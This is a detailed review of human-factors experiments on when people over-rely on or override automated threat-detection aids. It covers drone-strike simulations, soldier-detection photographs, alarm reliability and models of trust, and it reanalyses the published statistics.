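| **Payoffs** | Stated rewards or penalties for each kind of error | Mistaking caution about a costly error for bias |
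| **Difficulty** | Image sets matched on unaided accuracy and rotated across conditions | Crediting the aid with the effect of easier images |
| **Time pressure** | The same deadline for everyone, from about 3 to 15 seconds | Mistaking a lack of time to check for trust |
| **Workload and stress** | The same secondary tasks, with ratings or physiological checks | Blaming the aid for the effects of overload or anxiety |
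| **Order of advice** | A first judgement on every trial or on none | Mistaking enforced checking for independence |
| **Feedback** | After every trial, in practice only, or never | Mistaking ignorance of the aid's record for indifference to it |
| **Stated accuracy** | The same description for every aid, or an exact figure | Mistaking a response to the description for a response to performance |
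| **Trial order** | Randomised or yoked, with separate blocks for each aid | Confusing the effect of an early failure with that of low reliability |
| **Unaided baseline** | Blocks early and late in the session, on comparable images | Mistaking practice or habit for an effect of advice |

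## When do people follow wrong advice about a threat?

People are most likely to follow wrong advice about a threat when they are unsure of their own judgment and can't or don't check the advice. In an extreme case, the drone-warfare experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants couldn't check the robot's advice, which was random, but they still changed most of the judgments it contradicted. In other experiments, participants could inspect the evidence behind the advice, which makes it easier to see why they accepted errors.

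### A robot that guessed

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university sample, with an average age of 21. The second had 423 US adults recruited online, with an average age of 42. Beforehand, the researchers showed everyone pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe option.

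On each of 12 trials, participants briefly saw an aerial image and had to recall whether it contained an enemy or an ally symbol. They answered with no time limit and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed with them on half the trials and disagreed on the other half, regardless of the correct answer, so it was right about half the time. Participants then judged the image again, gave a new confidence rating, heard the robot's reaction and decided whether to fire.

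| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgments that were right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Judgments reversed after the robot agreed** | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| **Judgments reversed after the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final judgments that were right, disagreement trials only** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| **Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgment, disagreement trials only** | 61.9% | 66.7% |

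In both experiments, when the robot disagreed, participants were more likely to reverse a wrong first judgment than a right one. Based on averages from the first experiment, they reversed an estimated 72% of their wrong judgments and 53% of their right ones. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

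Participants also tended to switch when they were less confident in their first answer. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, while those who switched had started at 49. Switching did not make them surer, and their final confidence averaged 48. They seem to have adopted the robot's answer as the better of two guesses. The second experiment found much the same pattern, except that confidence rose slightly, from 50 to 54, among those who switched.

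The robot's agreement also had an effect. When it agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although the agreement carried no information. In the first experiment, the robot would have endorsed a mistaken first judgment on roughly one trial in seven.

### How far accuracy fell

The accuracy drops of 18 points in the first experiment and 24 in the second apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. Participants repeated nearly every answer on the other half of the trials, so their accuracy there can hardly have changed. Averaging the two halves gives a final accuracy of about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

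UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), gives a different impression. It reports that about 70% of first choices and 50% of final choices were right, without mentioning that the lower figure comes from disagreement trials. If people are right 70% of the time and reverse two-thirds of their answers after a disagreement, regardless of whether they were right, they keep a third of their right answers (23% of disagreement trials) and correct two-thirds of their wrong ones (20%). They are then right on 43% of those trials. Accuracy on the remaining trials is still 70%, so overall accuracy is about 57%.

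People changed their minds in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the robot. The opening of the release also gives this figure as the share of people who changed their minds, but nearly everyone could have given way on some trials and stood firm on others.

The 41.3% accuracy in the second experiment is puzzlingly low. If participants had reversed 67.3% of their answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen from 65% to about 45%. They chose which answers to reverse somewhat better than chance, so their accuracy should have stayed above 45%. Perhaps their first judgments were more accurate than average on the trials where the robot disagreed. If so, the advice lowered accuracy on those trials by more than a comparison with 65% suggests.

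### A body, a voice and a reputation for intelligence

Holbrook and colleagues expected a physically present robot to influence people more than a projected one. In the first experiment, about half the participants sat near a life-sized humanoid robot that moved its face, arms and torso, and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height. Participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 versus 3.86 out of 5), but its presence had no detectable effect on their reversals, decisions to fire or confidence.

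The second experiment compared three robots shown on a screen. The first was the same humanoid. The second, a box-like machine with cameras, spoke the same lines. The third looked like the second but, once the task began, gave its verdicts only as text and did not react to participants' choices. The reversal rates were 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1%, respectively.

Holbrook and colleagues report that the two talkative robots had modestly more influence, but the evidence is thin. With about 140 people per robot and six disagreements each, the margin of error on the difference between any two rates is at least 4.5 points, larger than any of the gaps. The researchers' test was statistically significant, but it compared reversals after disagreement with the very rare reversals after agreement, so a few unusual responses could have affected the result.

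Perceived intelligence was a better predictor. In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their judgments when it disagreed. Those in the second experiment also rated how capable they and the robot were at this task, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). They gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, but they were more accurate than the robot, since they were right 65% of the time and the robot's answers were random.

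The researchers take these ratings as evidence that people deferred because they thought the robot was competent, not just to be agreeable. That is plausible, but participants gave the ratings after the task, and someone who had deferred five times might have called the robot intelligent to make sense of deferring. The text-only machine is better evidence against social pressure, because it never reacted to participants' choices and they still reversed 65% of their judgments when it disagreed.

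### Was it overtrust?

Participants overtrusted the robot by Lee and See's definition, because they trusted it more than its abilities warranted. Holbrook and colleagues also argue that one might have expected people to disregard a partner that had admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. Whether participants should have disregarded it depends on what they could have known.

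Participants had several reasons to think the robot was good at the task. The researchers introduced it as a partner that would make an independent assessment. The robot said it was programmed to process such images, and in the first experiment it turned towards the pictures as if it were looking at them. It also agreed with the participant on the practice trial. A symbol shown for 650 milliseconds is hard for a person to remember but easy for a camera to record, so participants could sensibly have expected a working machine to do better than they did. The warning that the robot could make mistakes hardly counts against this, because it would be just as true of a machine that is right 95% of the time.

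Without feedback, participants could judge the robot's accuracy only by how often it agreed with them. If a participant is right 70% of the time, a robot that guesses will agree with them on 6 of 12 trials on average, and a robot that is right 90% of the time will agree on about 8. Participants would have had to notice two fewer agreements over the whole session, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. For example, exactly six agreements are only about twice as likely with the guessing robot as with the accurate one.

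Suppose a participant initially thought the robot was equally likely to be guessing or to be right 90% of the time. They would then expect it to be right 70% of the time. After seeing it agree with them on six of 12 trials, they should have lowered that estimate to about 64%. Participants' own accuracy was between 65% and 72%, so even this rather sceptical person should have thought the robot nearly as likely to be right as they were. Anyone who started with more faith in image-processing software had good reason to defer more often, especially on trials where their memory was vague.

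Zhang and colleagues note that seeing an aid make certain kinds of error can lead people to underestimate it. Participants got no feedback, so they never saw the robot make such an error, which may also have kept them from thinking less of it.

The experiments are good evidence that people will defer to a plausible machine when they are unsure and know little about its record, but much weaker evidence that they would keep deferring if they knew the record was poor. Telling half the participants that the robot was right 50% of the time would test this directly. Participants in the vehicle-selection experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* had more information, because the instructions told them which kinds of error to look for.

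People who are warned that advice may be wrong don't always defer to it. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* describes a target-engagement task in which a human or a computer gave participants directives on 54 trials. The experimenters warned participants that the directives might be incorrect and left the judgment to them. Less experienced participants ignored the directives altogether. Participants who took directives from the computer had lower accuracy scores, but that alone doesn't show that obeying wrong directives lowered their accuracy.

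### Failing to look and failing to believe

Researchers often attribute over-reliance to complacency or automation bias. Complacency usually means monitoring an aid too little, and automation bias is a tendency to let its advice replace one's own examination of the evidence. The terms overlap a good deal. For example, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) describes automation bias as accepting advice without checking the information that could confirm or refute it, which is hard to distinguish from complacency.

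It is more useful to ask what the person did with the evidence against the advice. Some people never look at it, while others look and then give it too little weight. The misuse rate is the same in both cases, but an experimenter can separate them by hiding the evidence behind a button and recording who presses it. Here are two invented operators who each receive 40 wrong recommendations:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
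|---|---|---|
| **Accepted without opening the evidence** | 20 of 24 | 3 of 4 |
| **Accepted after opening the evidence** | 4 of 16 | 21 of 36 |
| **Misuse rate** | 60% | 60% |

Operator A rarely looks but mostly gets it right after looking. Operator B looks nearly every time and still accepts most of the errors.

These counts need an unaided baseline, since some evidence is hard to read. If both operators would misjudge 20% of the same cases without advice, A's error rate after checking (25%) is close to the baseline and B's (58%) is far above it. The advice has evidently changed how B interprets the evidence. Selection may also bias the comparison, because A may check only when a recommendation already looks suspicious. An experimenter can reduce this bias by opening the evidence automatically on a random half of the trials.

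Making the evidence quicker to open, or requiring operators to open it, should help A but would do little for B, who already opens it. B might benefit more from judging the evidence before seeing the recommendation.

Checking an aid's advice takes time, so an operator with other work may reasonably skip some checks when the aid is usually right. To call skipped checks complacency, an experimenter has to show that the operator checked less than the aid's accuracy and the consequences of an error justified.

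Holbrook's participants don't fit either description well, because the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. They had nothing to check, and their only contrary evidence was a memory they already doubted. Holbrook and colleagues propose remedies that include making people deliberate before they receive advice, and they cite work by Buçinca and others in which such interventions reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But deliberation can't restore a forgotten symbol, and Holbrook's participants had already made a first judgment with no time limit and usually changed it when the robot disagreed.

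### A targeting task with evidence on the screen

Parasuraman and colleagues used a quite different task, in which participants can work out the correct answer from the display. A map shows three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. The participant has ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should engage it. The two must be within 20 kilometres of each other, the closest pair has priority, and distance from headquarters settles ties. An aid recommends a pairing such as "E2-A3", and an "Information" button displays the distances on which the recommendation is based.

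The participants were 100 adults aged 18 to 28. They did 50 trials without an aid and 50 with an aid that was always right. They then did 200 trials on which the aid was right 160 times and wrong 40 times. The experimenters had told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

Participants made the correct choice on about 83% of trials without the aid, 94% with the perfect aid and 89% with the imperfect one. They were less accurate when the imperfect aid was wrong than when it was right. Even if they made no mistakes on the 160 trials with right advice, they would have needed the correct answer on about 44% of the others to reach 89% overall, so they accepted at most about 56% of the wrong recommendations. They also did better than the aid would have done alone. Some of the improvement with the aids may be due to practice, because the unaided trials always came first.

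Participants also took longer to decide when the recommendation was wrong. At least some of them must have noticed that it conflicted with the map, because if they had all been copying the aid, they would have taken equally long whether it was right or wrong.

Button presses provide further evidence that checking matters. Parasuraman and colleagues compared two groups of 50 people, and the group that pressed the button more often was more accurate when the aid was wrong but no more accurate when it was right. We would expect this pattern if failing to check causes over-reliance. However, the researchers did not assign people to check more or less, so those who checked more often may also have been better at reading the map.

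Button presses are an imperfect record of whether participants checked the recommendation in this task. The map stayed in view, so a participant could judge the distances by eye without using the button. The button also displayed distances only for the recommended units, so a participant still had to compare them with the alternatives to find a better pairing. Someone who pressed the button and accepted a wrong recommendation may have discounted the evidence or run out of time to finish the comparison.

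### Why a recommendation can cost more than information

An aid can also make checking more or less necessary, depending on how much of the decision it takes over. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied this in 2007 with an earlier version of the targeting task. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, describes the four types of help they compared:

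| Type of automation | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| **Information** | Every possible pairing, with the distances between units |
| **Low decision** | Every possible pairing, in order of priority |
| **Medium decision** | The three best pairings |
| **High decision** | One recommended pairing |

The automation was right on either 60% or 80% of trials. When it was right, participants decided faster than they did unaided but no more accurately. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell below the unaided level.

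At 80% reliability, the automation's errors reduced accuracy more when it ranked or recommended pairings than when it only listed distances. At 60%, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of automation. A likely explanation is that participants who see only distances have to make the comparison themselves, which requires thinking about the map on every trial. With a recommendation, they can skip the comparison, and they have little reason to make it when the aid is right four times in five.

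Hora de Carvalho describes two other experiments with similar results. Crocoll and Coury found that people using an imperfect aid performed better when it gave only status information than when it gave decision support. In a flight simulator experiment, Sarter and Schroeder found that errors in decision support were more harmful than errors in status information.

The 2007 experiment doesn't prove that people stopped looking, though. With the single recommendation, some of the underlying data was not immediately accessible, so checking was harder as well as less necessary. A display that recommended one pairing and kept all the distances in view would separate the two explanations. A wrong figure in a list and a wrong recommendation also may not be equally serious errors, in which case some of the difference in their effects comes from the errors themselves.

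Participants' trust ratings would have been a poor guide to the danger of following wrong advice. They trusted decision automation more than information automation, even though errors in decision automation hurt their performance more at 80% reliability. Their ratings also did not differ significantly between the 60% and 80% reliable versions.

Decision automation also had advantages. Participants with the single recommendation responded faster to a second task, monitoring communications, and participants with only the list of distances reported a higher workload. A designer who removes the recommendation gives up those benefits on every trial to improve performance on the one trial in five when the aid is wrong. That may be worthwhile if a wrong engagement could kill friendly troops, and a mistake if an operator without the recommendation would be too overloaded to notice a call for help.

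## When do people override advice that is right?

People often override correct advice once they have made up their own minds, particularly if they have seen the aid make mistakes. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Cameron University, where students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post. Most preferred their own judgments even after learning that a machine's were better.

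### The soldier in the photograph

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes several of these experiments. Participants saw about 200 photographs for three quarters of a second each. Roughly half contained one soldier, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden. A "contrast detector" responded to each photograph with either the word "present" and a red circle or the word "absent" and a green one. The experimenters described it as a program that scanned for contrasts suggesting a human figure.

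In one version, participants saw the aid's verdict before they answered. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports on 91 students who judged 226 photographs, some without help and some with a detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They had no time limit, and the experimenters told them that both kinds of error were equally serious. Students with the detector erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse, however reliable the detector was.

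These are rates per piece of advice, though, and a good detector gives far more right advice than wrong. Applying the two rates to 226 photographs gives roughly these numbers of errors per student:

| Detector's reliability | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 24 | 18 |
| **75%** | 15 | 22 |
| **90%** | 6 | 26 |

The figures are rough because the published rates are averages across the three detectors, and the researchers estimated them with signal detection theory instead of counting errors. Still, students with the best detector probably got many more answers wrong by overriding its correct advice than by following its wrong advice.

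### Choosing between oneself and the detector

In other experiments, students recorded their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the detector's verdict. After 200 photographs, the experimenters told some students how many errors they had made and how many the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for every correct decision.

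Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions over the detector's. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Moes and others, in which 67% of students ignored the aid even though they knew it had made half as many errors as they had. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports the same preference for self-reliance in three experiments with nearly 275 students, probably including some of the same data.

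The incentive to choose the detector was weak. Suppose a student is wrong on 40 of 200 photographs and the detector on 20. The student can expect to earn $4.00 if paid for their own decisions and $4.50 if paid for the detector's. Many people would give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work, and some students gave that reason when the experimenters asked them to justify their choice. One wrote that earnings "should be based on how well I did or didn't do".

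This sense of obligation was more common among students whose aid was another person (24 students, 44%) than among those with the detector (9 students, 17%). Another 23% of participants in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. In a group whose aid had made about as many errors as the students had, 71% correctly explained that switching would not earn them more, so their choice is not evidence of under-reliance.

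A student may choose the less accurate source because they misjudge which is better, or because they prefer their own judgment even when they know the detector is better. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call the second an intent error. They proposed that people become less willing to use automation as they invest more in performing well without it. They named this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Better information about the detector can correct a misjudgment, but it won't do much to change the choice of someone who wants to outperform the detector.

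### Seeing the detector fail

The students had expected the detector to do very well, so low expectations can't explain their choices. Before starting, and after hearing that their aid was imperfect, students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 trials, while those with a human aid predicted about 46. Someone who expects a machine to be right 93% of the time will be disappointed by one that is right 85% of the time, even if they themselves are right only 75%.

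Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), using the same task. Participants initially considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Explaining why the detector might err prevented much of this loss of trust and increased reliance, but it did so even when the detector did not deserve the trust.

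That side effect makes sense if an explanation tells people what kind of mistakes to expect but not how many. A person who knows that a detector looks for contrasts can dismiss a ridiculous error as a quirk of the method, and will be just as forgiving of a detector that makes such errors constantly. Accurate figures on how often the detector errs are more useful for deciding how much to rely on it. In a 2000 experiment by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce, feedback on the detector's superior performance reduced disuse, whether it came after each trial, at the end or both.

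### An aid better or worse than its user

It is hard to tell from the soldier experiments whether students trusted the detector too little or themselves too much. Wiczorek and Meyer measured people's trust in the aid and in themselves, and gave them an aid that was either clearly better or clearly worse than they were at the task.

The participants, 80 students at Tel Aviv University, played quality inspectors. Each picture contained vertical bars whose length indicated whether a product was faulty, but the lengths for good and faulty products overlapped. One second after the picture appeared, the aid displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". The task had the same structure as a yes/no threat judgment, although it involved no threats. Products were faulty in half the pictures. Participants earned points for correct answers and lost the same number for wrong ones, and each point was a ticket in a small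 cash lottery.

Both kinds of advice were right 90% of the time with the better aid and 70% of the time with the poorer one. Without an aid, the students had a sensitivity of 1.79, which corresponds to being right about 81% of the time. They all practised with their aid for 80 trials and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did 200 more trials with the aid, but only half the students still got feedback.

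Wiczorek and Meyer measured use of the aid by how far students shifted the amount of evidence they demanded after each kind of report. The ideal shift for someone who makes errors independently of the aid is

ideal shift = ln(chance the advice is right / chance it is wrong) / d′(person)

With the better aid, this is ln(0.9/0.1)/1.79, or 1.23. The table compares the students' results with that standard. The ideal shift and best possible sensitivity are calculated from the experiment's design, and the other rows are the published averages.

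| | Better aid | Poorer aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity of the aid alone** | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| **Sensitivity of student and aid, without feedback** | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| **Sensitivity of student and aid, with feedback** | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| **Best possible sensitivity of student and aid** | 2.83 | 1.98 |
| **Shift after "Sort out" / "Pass", without feedback** | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.2 |
| **Shift after "Sort out" / "Pass", with feedback** | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
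| **Ideal shift** | 1.23 | 0.47 |

Without feedback, students under-used the better aid. They did not perform reliably better with it than they had alone, and they would have done much better by copying it. Feedback brought their performance close to the aid's.

An aid that is less accurate than its user can still help when the user is unsure. An ideal user of the poorer aid would have reached a sensitivity of 1.98, better than the students managed alone. Wiczorek and Meyer also conclude that students over-used this aid and should have ignored it because it was less accurate than they were. But giving the advice too much weight would, by itself, have made students do worse than they had alone only if they had shifted by more than about 1.0, and their average shifts were much smaller.

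Over-reliance does not convincingly explain why the students as a group performed worse, although averages can hide a few who followed the poorer aid far too closely. Something else probably lowered their performance. They may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, or been tired, since the long block with the aid always came last.

### Trust against self-confidence

The ratings did not fit the idea that people follow an aid if they trust it more than themselves and otherwise decide alone. After practice, students trusted the better aid about as much as their own unaided decisions, although the aid was far more accurate. Trust averaged 3.35 out of 5 and self-confidence 3.48, a difference small enough to be chance. Trust in the poorer aid averaged 2.53, well below self-confidence, so by this idea those students would have decided alone, but they gave its advice some weight.

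More self-confident students used the aid no less than others. Trust correlated with all-clear acceptance (0.31) and with the sensitivity of student and aid together (0.32), but not with compliance. However, these correlations combined students from both aid groups, and those with the better aid both trusted it more and followed it more. The correlations could therefore arise even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

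The experiment also tests the hypothesis fairly roughly, because someone who rates both their trust in the machine and their confidence in their own decisions as 3 may not consider the machine and themselves equally accurate. If participants instead estimated how many trials they and the machine would each get right, both estimates would be on the same scale. The researchers could then test whether the difference between a person's two estimates predicts what that person does, which the separate correlations don't show.

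Feedback seems to have changed behaviour without changing trust. Trust in the better aid averaged 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, and the analysis found no effect, contrary to the abstract's claim that feedback increased trust. Students' confidence in the decisions they made with the aid did rise. Learning the result of each trial may have helped them settle on a workable strategy without changing how they felt about the aid.

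### When the aid's answer is "unknown"

Soldiers rarely get feedback in combat, so they may have to rely on what they've been told about how often an aid is right. Some combat identification aids send a signal to a distant person. If a friendly transponder replies, the aid reports a friend. If nothing replies, it reports "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

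How much a soldier should make of "unknown" depends on how often transponders fail and how many friends are nearby. Imagine 100 figures, half of them friends and half enemies, with no civilians:

| Friendly transponders that fail | Friends reported as "unknown" | Enemies reported as "unknown" | "Unknown" figures that are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| **50%** | 25 | 50 | 67% |

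Soldiers who take the aid's "unknown" response to mean "enemy" will kill friends, but ignoring it will make them hesitate over enemies that the aid has helped to identify. In simulations of this task, participants can also use uniforms and equipment to tell friends from enemies, so they should need less evidence of hostility after an "unknown" response when it usually indicates an enemy.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people adjust their reliance on an aid to match its reliability in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). All 24 participants worked without an aid and with aids of different reliability, but the researchers told only half of them how reliable each aid was. They measured reliance by comparing each person's readiness to treat a figure as hostile with and without the aid. Participants who were told the aids' reliability adjusted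 their reliance more appropriately than those who weren't.

Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not directly correlated. This could mean that knowing the aid's reliability figure affects behaviour only when people also come to trust the aid. But a study of 24 participants could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so the benefit of telling people the figure is better supported.

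### Alarms that are usually false

People may also override correct advice because earlier advice of the same kind was wrong. This cry-wolf effect makes operators slower to respond to alarms and less likely to respond at all.

False alarms can also make people less likely to use an aid's other advice. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms mainly reduced compliance with alarms, while misses mainly reduced acceptance of all-clears. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and others, false alarms reduced both, perhaps because they lowered trust in the whole system. People are expected to act on an alarm, so they often find out when it was false, but they may not notice a miss. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a doctoral dissertation, participants also trusted an aid less and rated it as less reliable when its errors were more recent.

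False alarms reduce compliance only if people recognise them as false. In Knocton's study, uninformed sonar novices got no feedback while they used the mine detector. They may have answered "mine" more readily with the alarm-prone version because they took the extra alarms as evidence of more mines.

Lower compliance is also not always a mistake. Suppose an aid checks 1,000 sites, 50 of which contain a threat. It detects 45 of the threats and raises 190 false alarms, so only 19% of its alarms are right. Two operators inspect every alarm, and each accepts 85 and overrides 150:

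| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alarms accepted** | 41 | 16 |
| **Right alarms overridden** | 4 | 29 |
| **False alarms accepted** | 44 | 69 |
| **False alarms overridden** | 146 | 121 |
| **Compliance** | 36% | 36% |
| **Cost, if overriding a right alarm is ten times worse than accepting a false one** | 84 | 359 |

Accepting every alarm would give a penalty of 190 on the same scale. Operator A does much better by using the photographs to pick out most of the false alarms, so A's discounting is justified even though A overrides right advice four times. Operator B overrides right and false alarms at almost the same rate and would do better to accept them all. B under-relies on the aid, but the two operators look equally sceptical if we measure only compliance.

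If the two errors were equally bad, ignoring every alarm would give a total penalty of 45, compared with 48 for A and 98 for B. B's problem would then be accepting too many alarms.

In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and others reduced the cry-wolf effect by publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. This approach would probably help operator B more than operator A, who might start accepting alarms that the photographs contradicted. It would also be harmful if the alarm was not trustworthy.

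### Why one task produces under-reliance and another over-reliance

People who give every aid moderate weight will under-use an excellent one and over-use a poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people weight aids this way because they treat an aid as a teammate, and feel they should take some of its advice but also contribute something themselves. They cite an experiment on advice between people in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice novices gave them, while novices took no more than 40% of the advice they were offered.

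Bartlett and McCarley's dot sorters also seemed to adjust too little. People need to adjust more as the aid improves and as their own task gets harder. With a 90% reliable aid, the ideal shift is 1.23 for a person with a sensitivity of 1.79, and 2.2 for a person with a sensitivity of 1. People who always adjust by about the same amount will therefore waste more of the aid's help the more they need it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, tested whether this happens and found that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

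Whether people see the aid's errors also matters. The students in the soldier experiments could learn that the detector had failed, and most of them rejected it even when it was better than they were. The participants in Holbrook's drone experiments never found out that their robot's advice was random, and they usually deferred to it.

Some of that contrast probably arises because the two groups answered different questions. Holbrook's participants decided one trial at a time and could defer to the advice when their memory was vague. The Cameron students had to choose one source for all ten paid trials, including those on which they had clearly seen a soldier. A person could reasonably want help with the difficult photographs without wanting to hand over all ten decisions.

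Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and tend to overestimate themselves. If so, improving the aid won't make people rely on it more until they believe it is more reliable than they are. This could explain why some experiments find that an aid's reliability hardly affects reliance. But Wiczorek and Meyer's results count against a simple version of this explanation, since their students gave some weight to an aid they trusted less than themselves.

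People may keep their own judgment even when they get a second opinion. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*) gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants heavily underused both. When two advisers disagree, the participant has a reason to doubt each of them.

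The effort of working without the aid also affects which error is more common. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people relied too much on automated monitoring when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task. The Cameron students who answered first had already done the work when they saw the detector's result, so accepting it saved them no effort. Switching between manual and automatic control can also take effort. In Lee and Moray's simulation of a juice pasteurisation plant, participants rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

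The effect of high stakes is less clear. Dzindolet and colleagues expect soldiers in combat to put more effort into their own judgments and so neglect their aids, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned their automated systems off. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the laboratory, presumably because students would have had more reason to choose the better source. Both predictions are plausible, but their experiments never varied the stakes. Wiczorek and Meyer cite one experiment that varied them, in which people did more of the task by hand as the risk increased.

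## How does reliance change with experience and fatigue, and how do people differ?

People tend to check an automated detector less as they get used to it, at least when each check takes them away from another task. Chung and Yang used a drone surveillance task from X. Jessie Yang's group at the University of Michigan. Participants have to leave a joystick tracking task to look at the photographs. Tracking earns up to ten points per trial and the threat decision up to five.

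### Less checking, better tracking

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 university students 100 trials of this task. The detector raised 30 alarms, of which 21 were right, and gave 70 all-clears, of which 59 were right. The students didn't know these figures in advance, but got feedback on their performance after every trial.

The researchers defined compliance and all-clear acceptance more narrowly than most, counting only advice that a student followed without looking at the photographs. They divided the session into quarters of 25 trials:

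| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms followed unchecked** | 29% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| **All-clears followed unchecked** | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| **Tracking score (out of 250)** | 156 | 182 | 200 | 202 |
| **Detection score (out of 125)** | 102 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

Most of the change came in the first half of the session. By the end, students were scoring 46 more points per quarter on tracking, and their detection scores had hardly changed. Schuler and Yang attribute the better tracking to the time students saved by checking less. The share of each trial students spent on the tracking screen rose from 89% to 94%. Practice with the joystick probably helped too, but we can't tell how much without a group that worked unaided.

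The scoring system made it sensible to check less. Suppose a student reports a threat one second after an unchecked alarm or three seconds after a checked one, and never makes a mistake after looking at the photographs. The student then earns an average of 3.15 detection points per alarm by following it blindly and 3.95 by checking it. For an all-clear, the averages are 4.21 and 4.76. Checking therefore raises the total score only if the student loses less than about 0.8 tracking points by checking an alarm, or 0.55 by checking an all-clear. A student who misses a second or two of tracking could easily lose more than that. The smaller gain from checking all-clears is also consistent with the students' greater willingness to accept them unchecked.

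### Counting successes and failures

The students presumably checked less because they had learned something about the detector. To describe how such learning affects trust, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which a person keeps a running tally of the aid's successes and failures:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α stands for the person's favourable experience and β for their unfavourable experience, including any expectations they started with. α increases by a weight wₛ each time the aid is right, and β increases by a weight w_f each time it is wrong. In the full model, α and β define a beta distribution, which shows how likely each level of trust is, and the formula gives the average of that distribution.

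Take an invented person who starts with α = 6 and β = 4 and gives failures twice the weight of successes (wₛ = 1 and w_f = 2):

| Aid's judgment | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Right | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Right | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Right | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |

Three successes and one failure leave this person's trust where it began. The failure alone lowers it by almost ten percentage points because the person has seen so little of the aid. After 100 trials with an aid that is right 70% of the time, α is 76, β is 64 and trust is 0.54. One more failure lowers it by less than one percentage point.

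If the aid's reliability stays at r, trust eventually settles at

r × wₛ / [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

For the invented person, trust settles at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54, although the aid is right 70% of the time. Trust settles at the aid's true reliability only if the two weights are equal. The model can therefore describe someone who learns steadily from experience and still ends up trusting the aid too much or too little.

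Guo and Yang tested the model on the trust ratings of 39 people who had done the surveillance task with detectors that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. But they gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. When they gave it only every 25th, the error rose to 0.085. They also didn't compare the model with the assumption that trust stays at the last reported value, which would be accurate for people whose ratings barely change.

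For most of these people, failures had the larger weight. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) also found that failures changed trust more than successes did. But this result doesn't require unequal weights. Someone who already trusts an aid expects it to be right, so they learn little from a success and more from a failure. Even with equal weights, the formula gives a larger change after a failure whenever trust is above 0.5.

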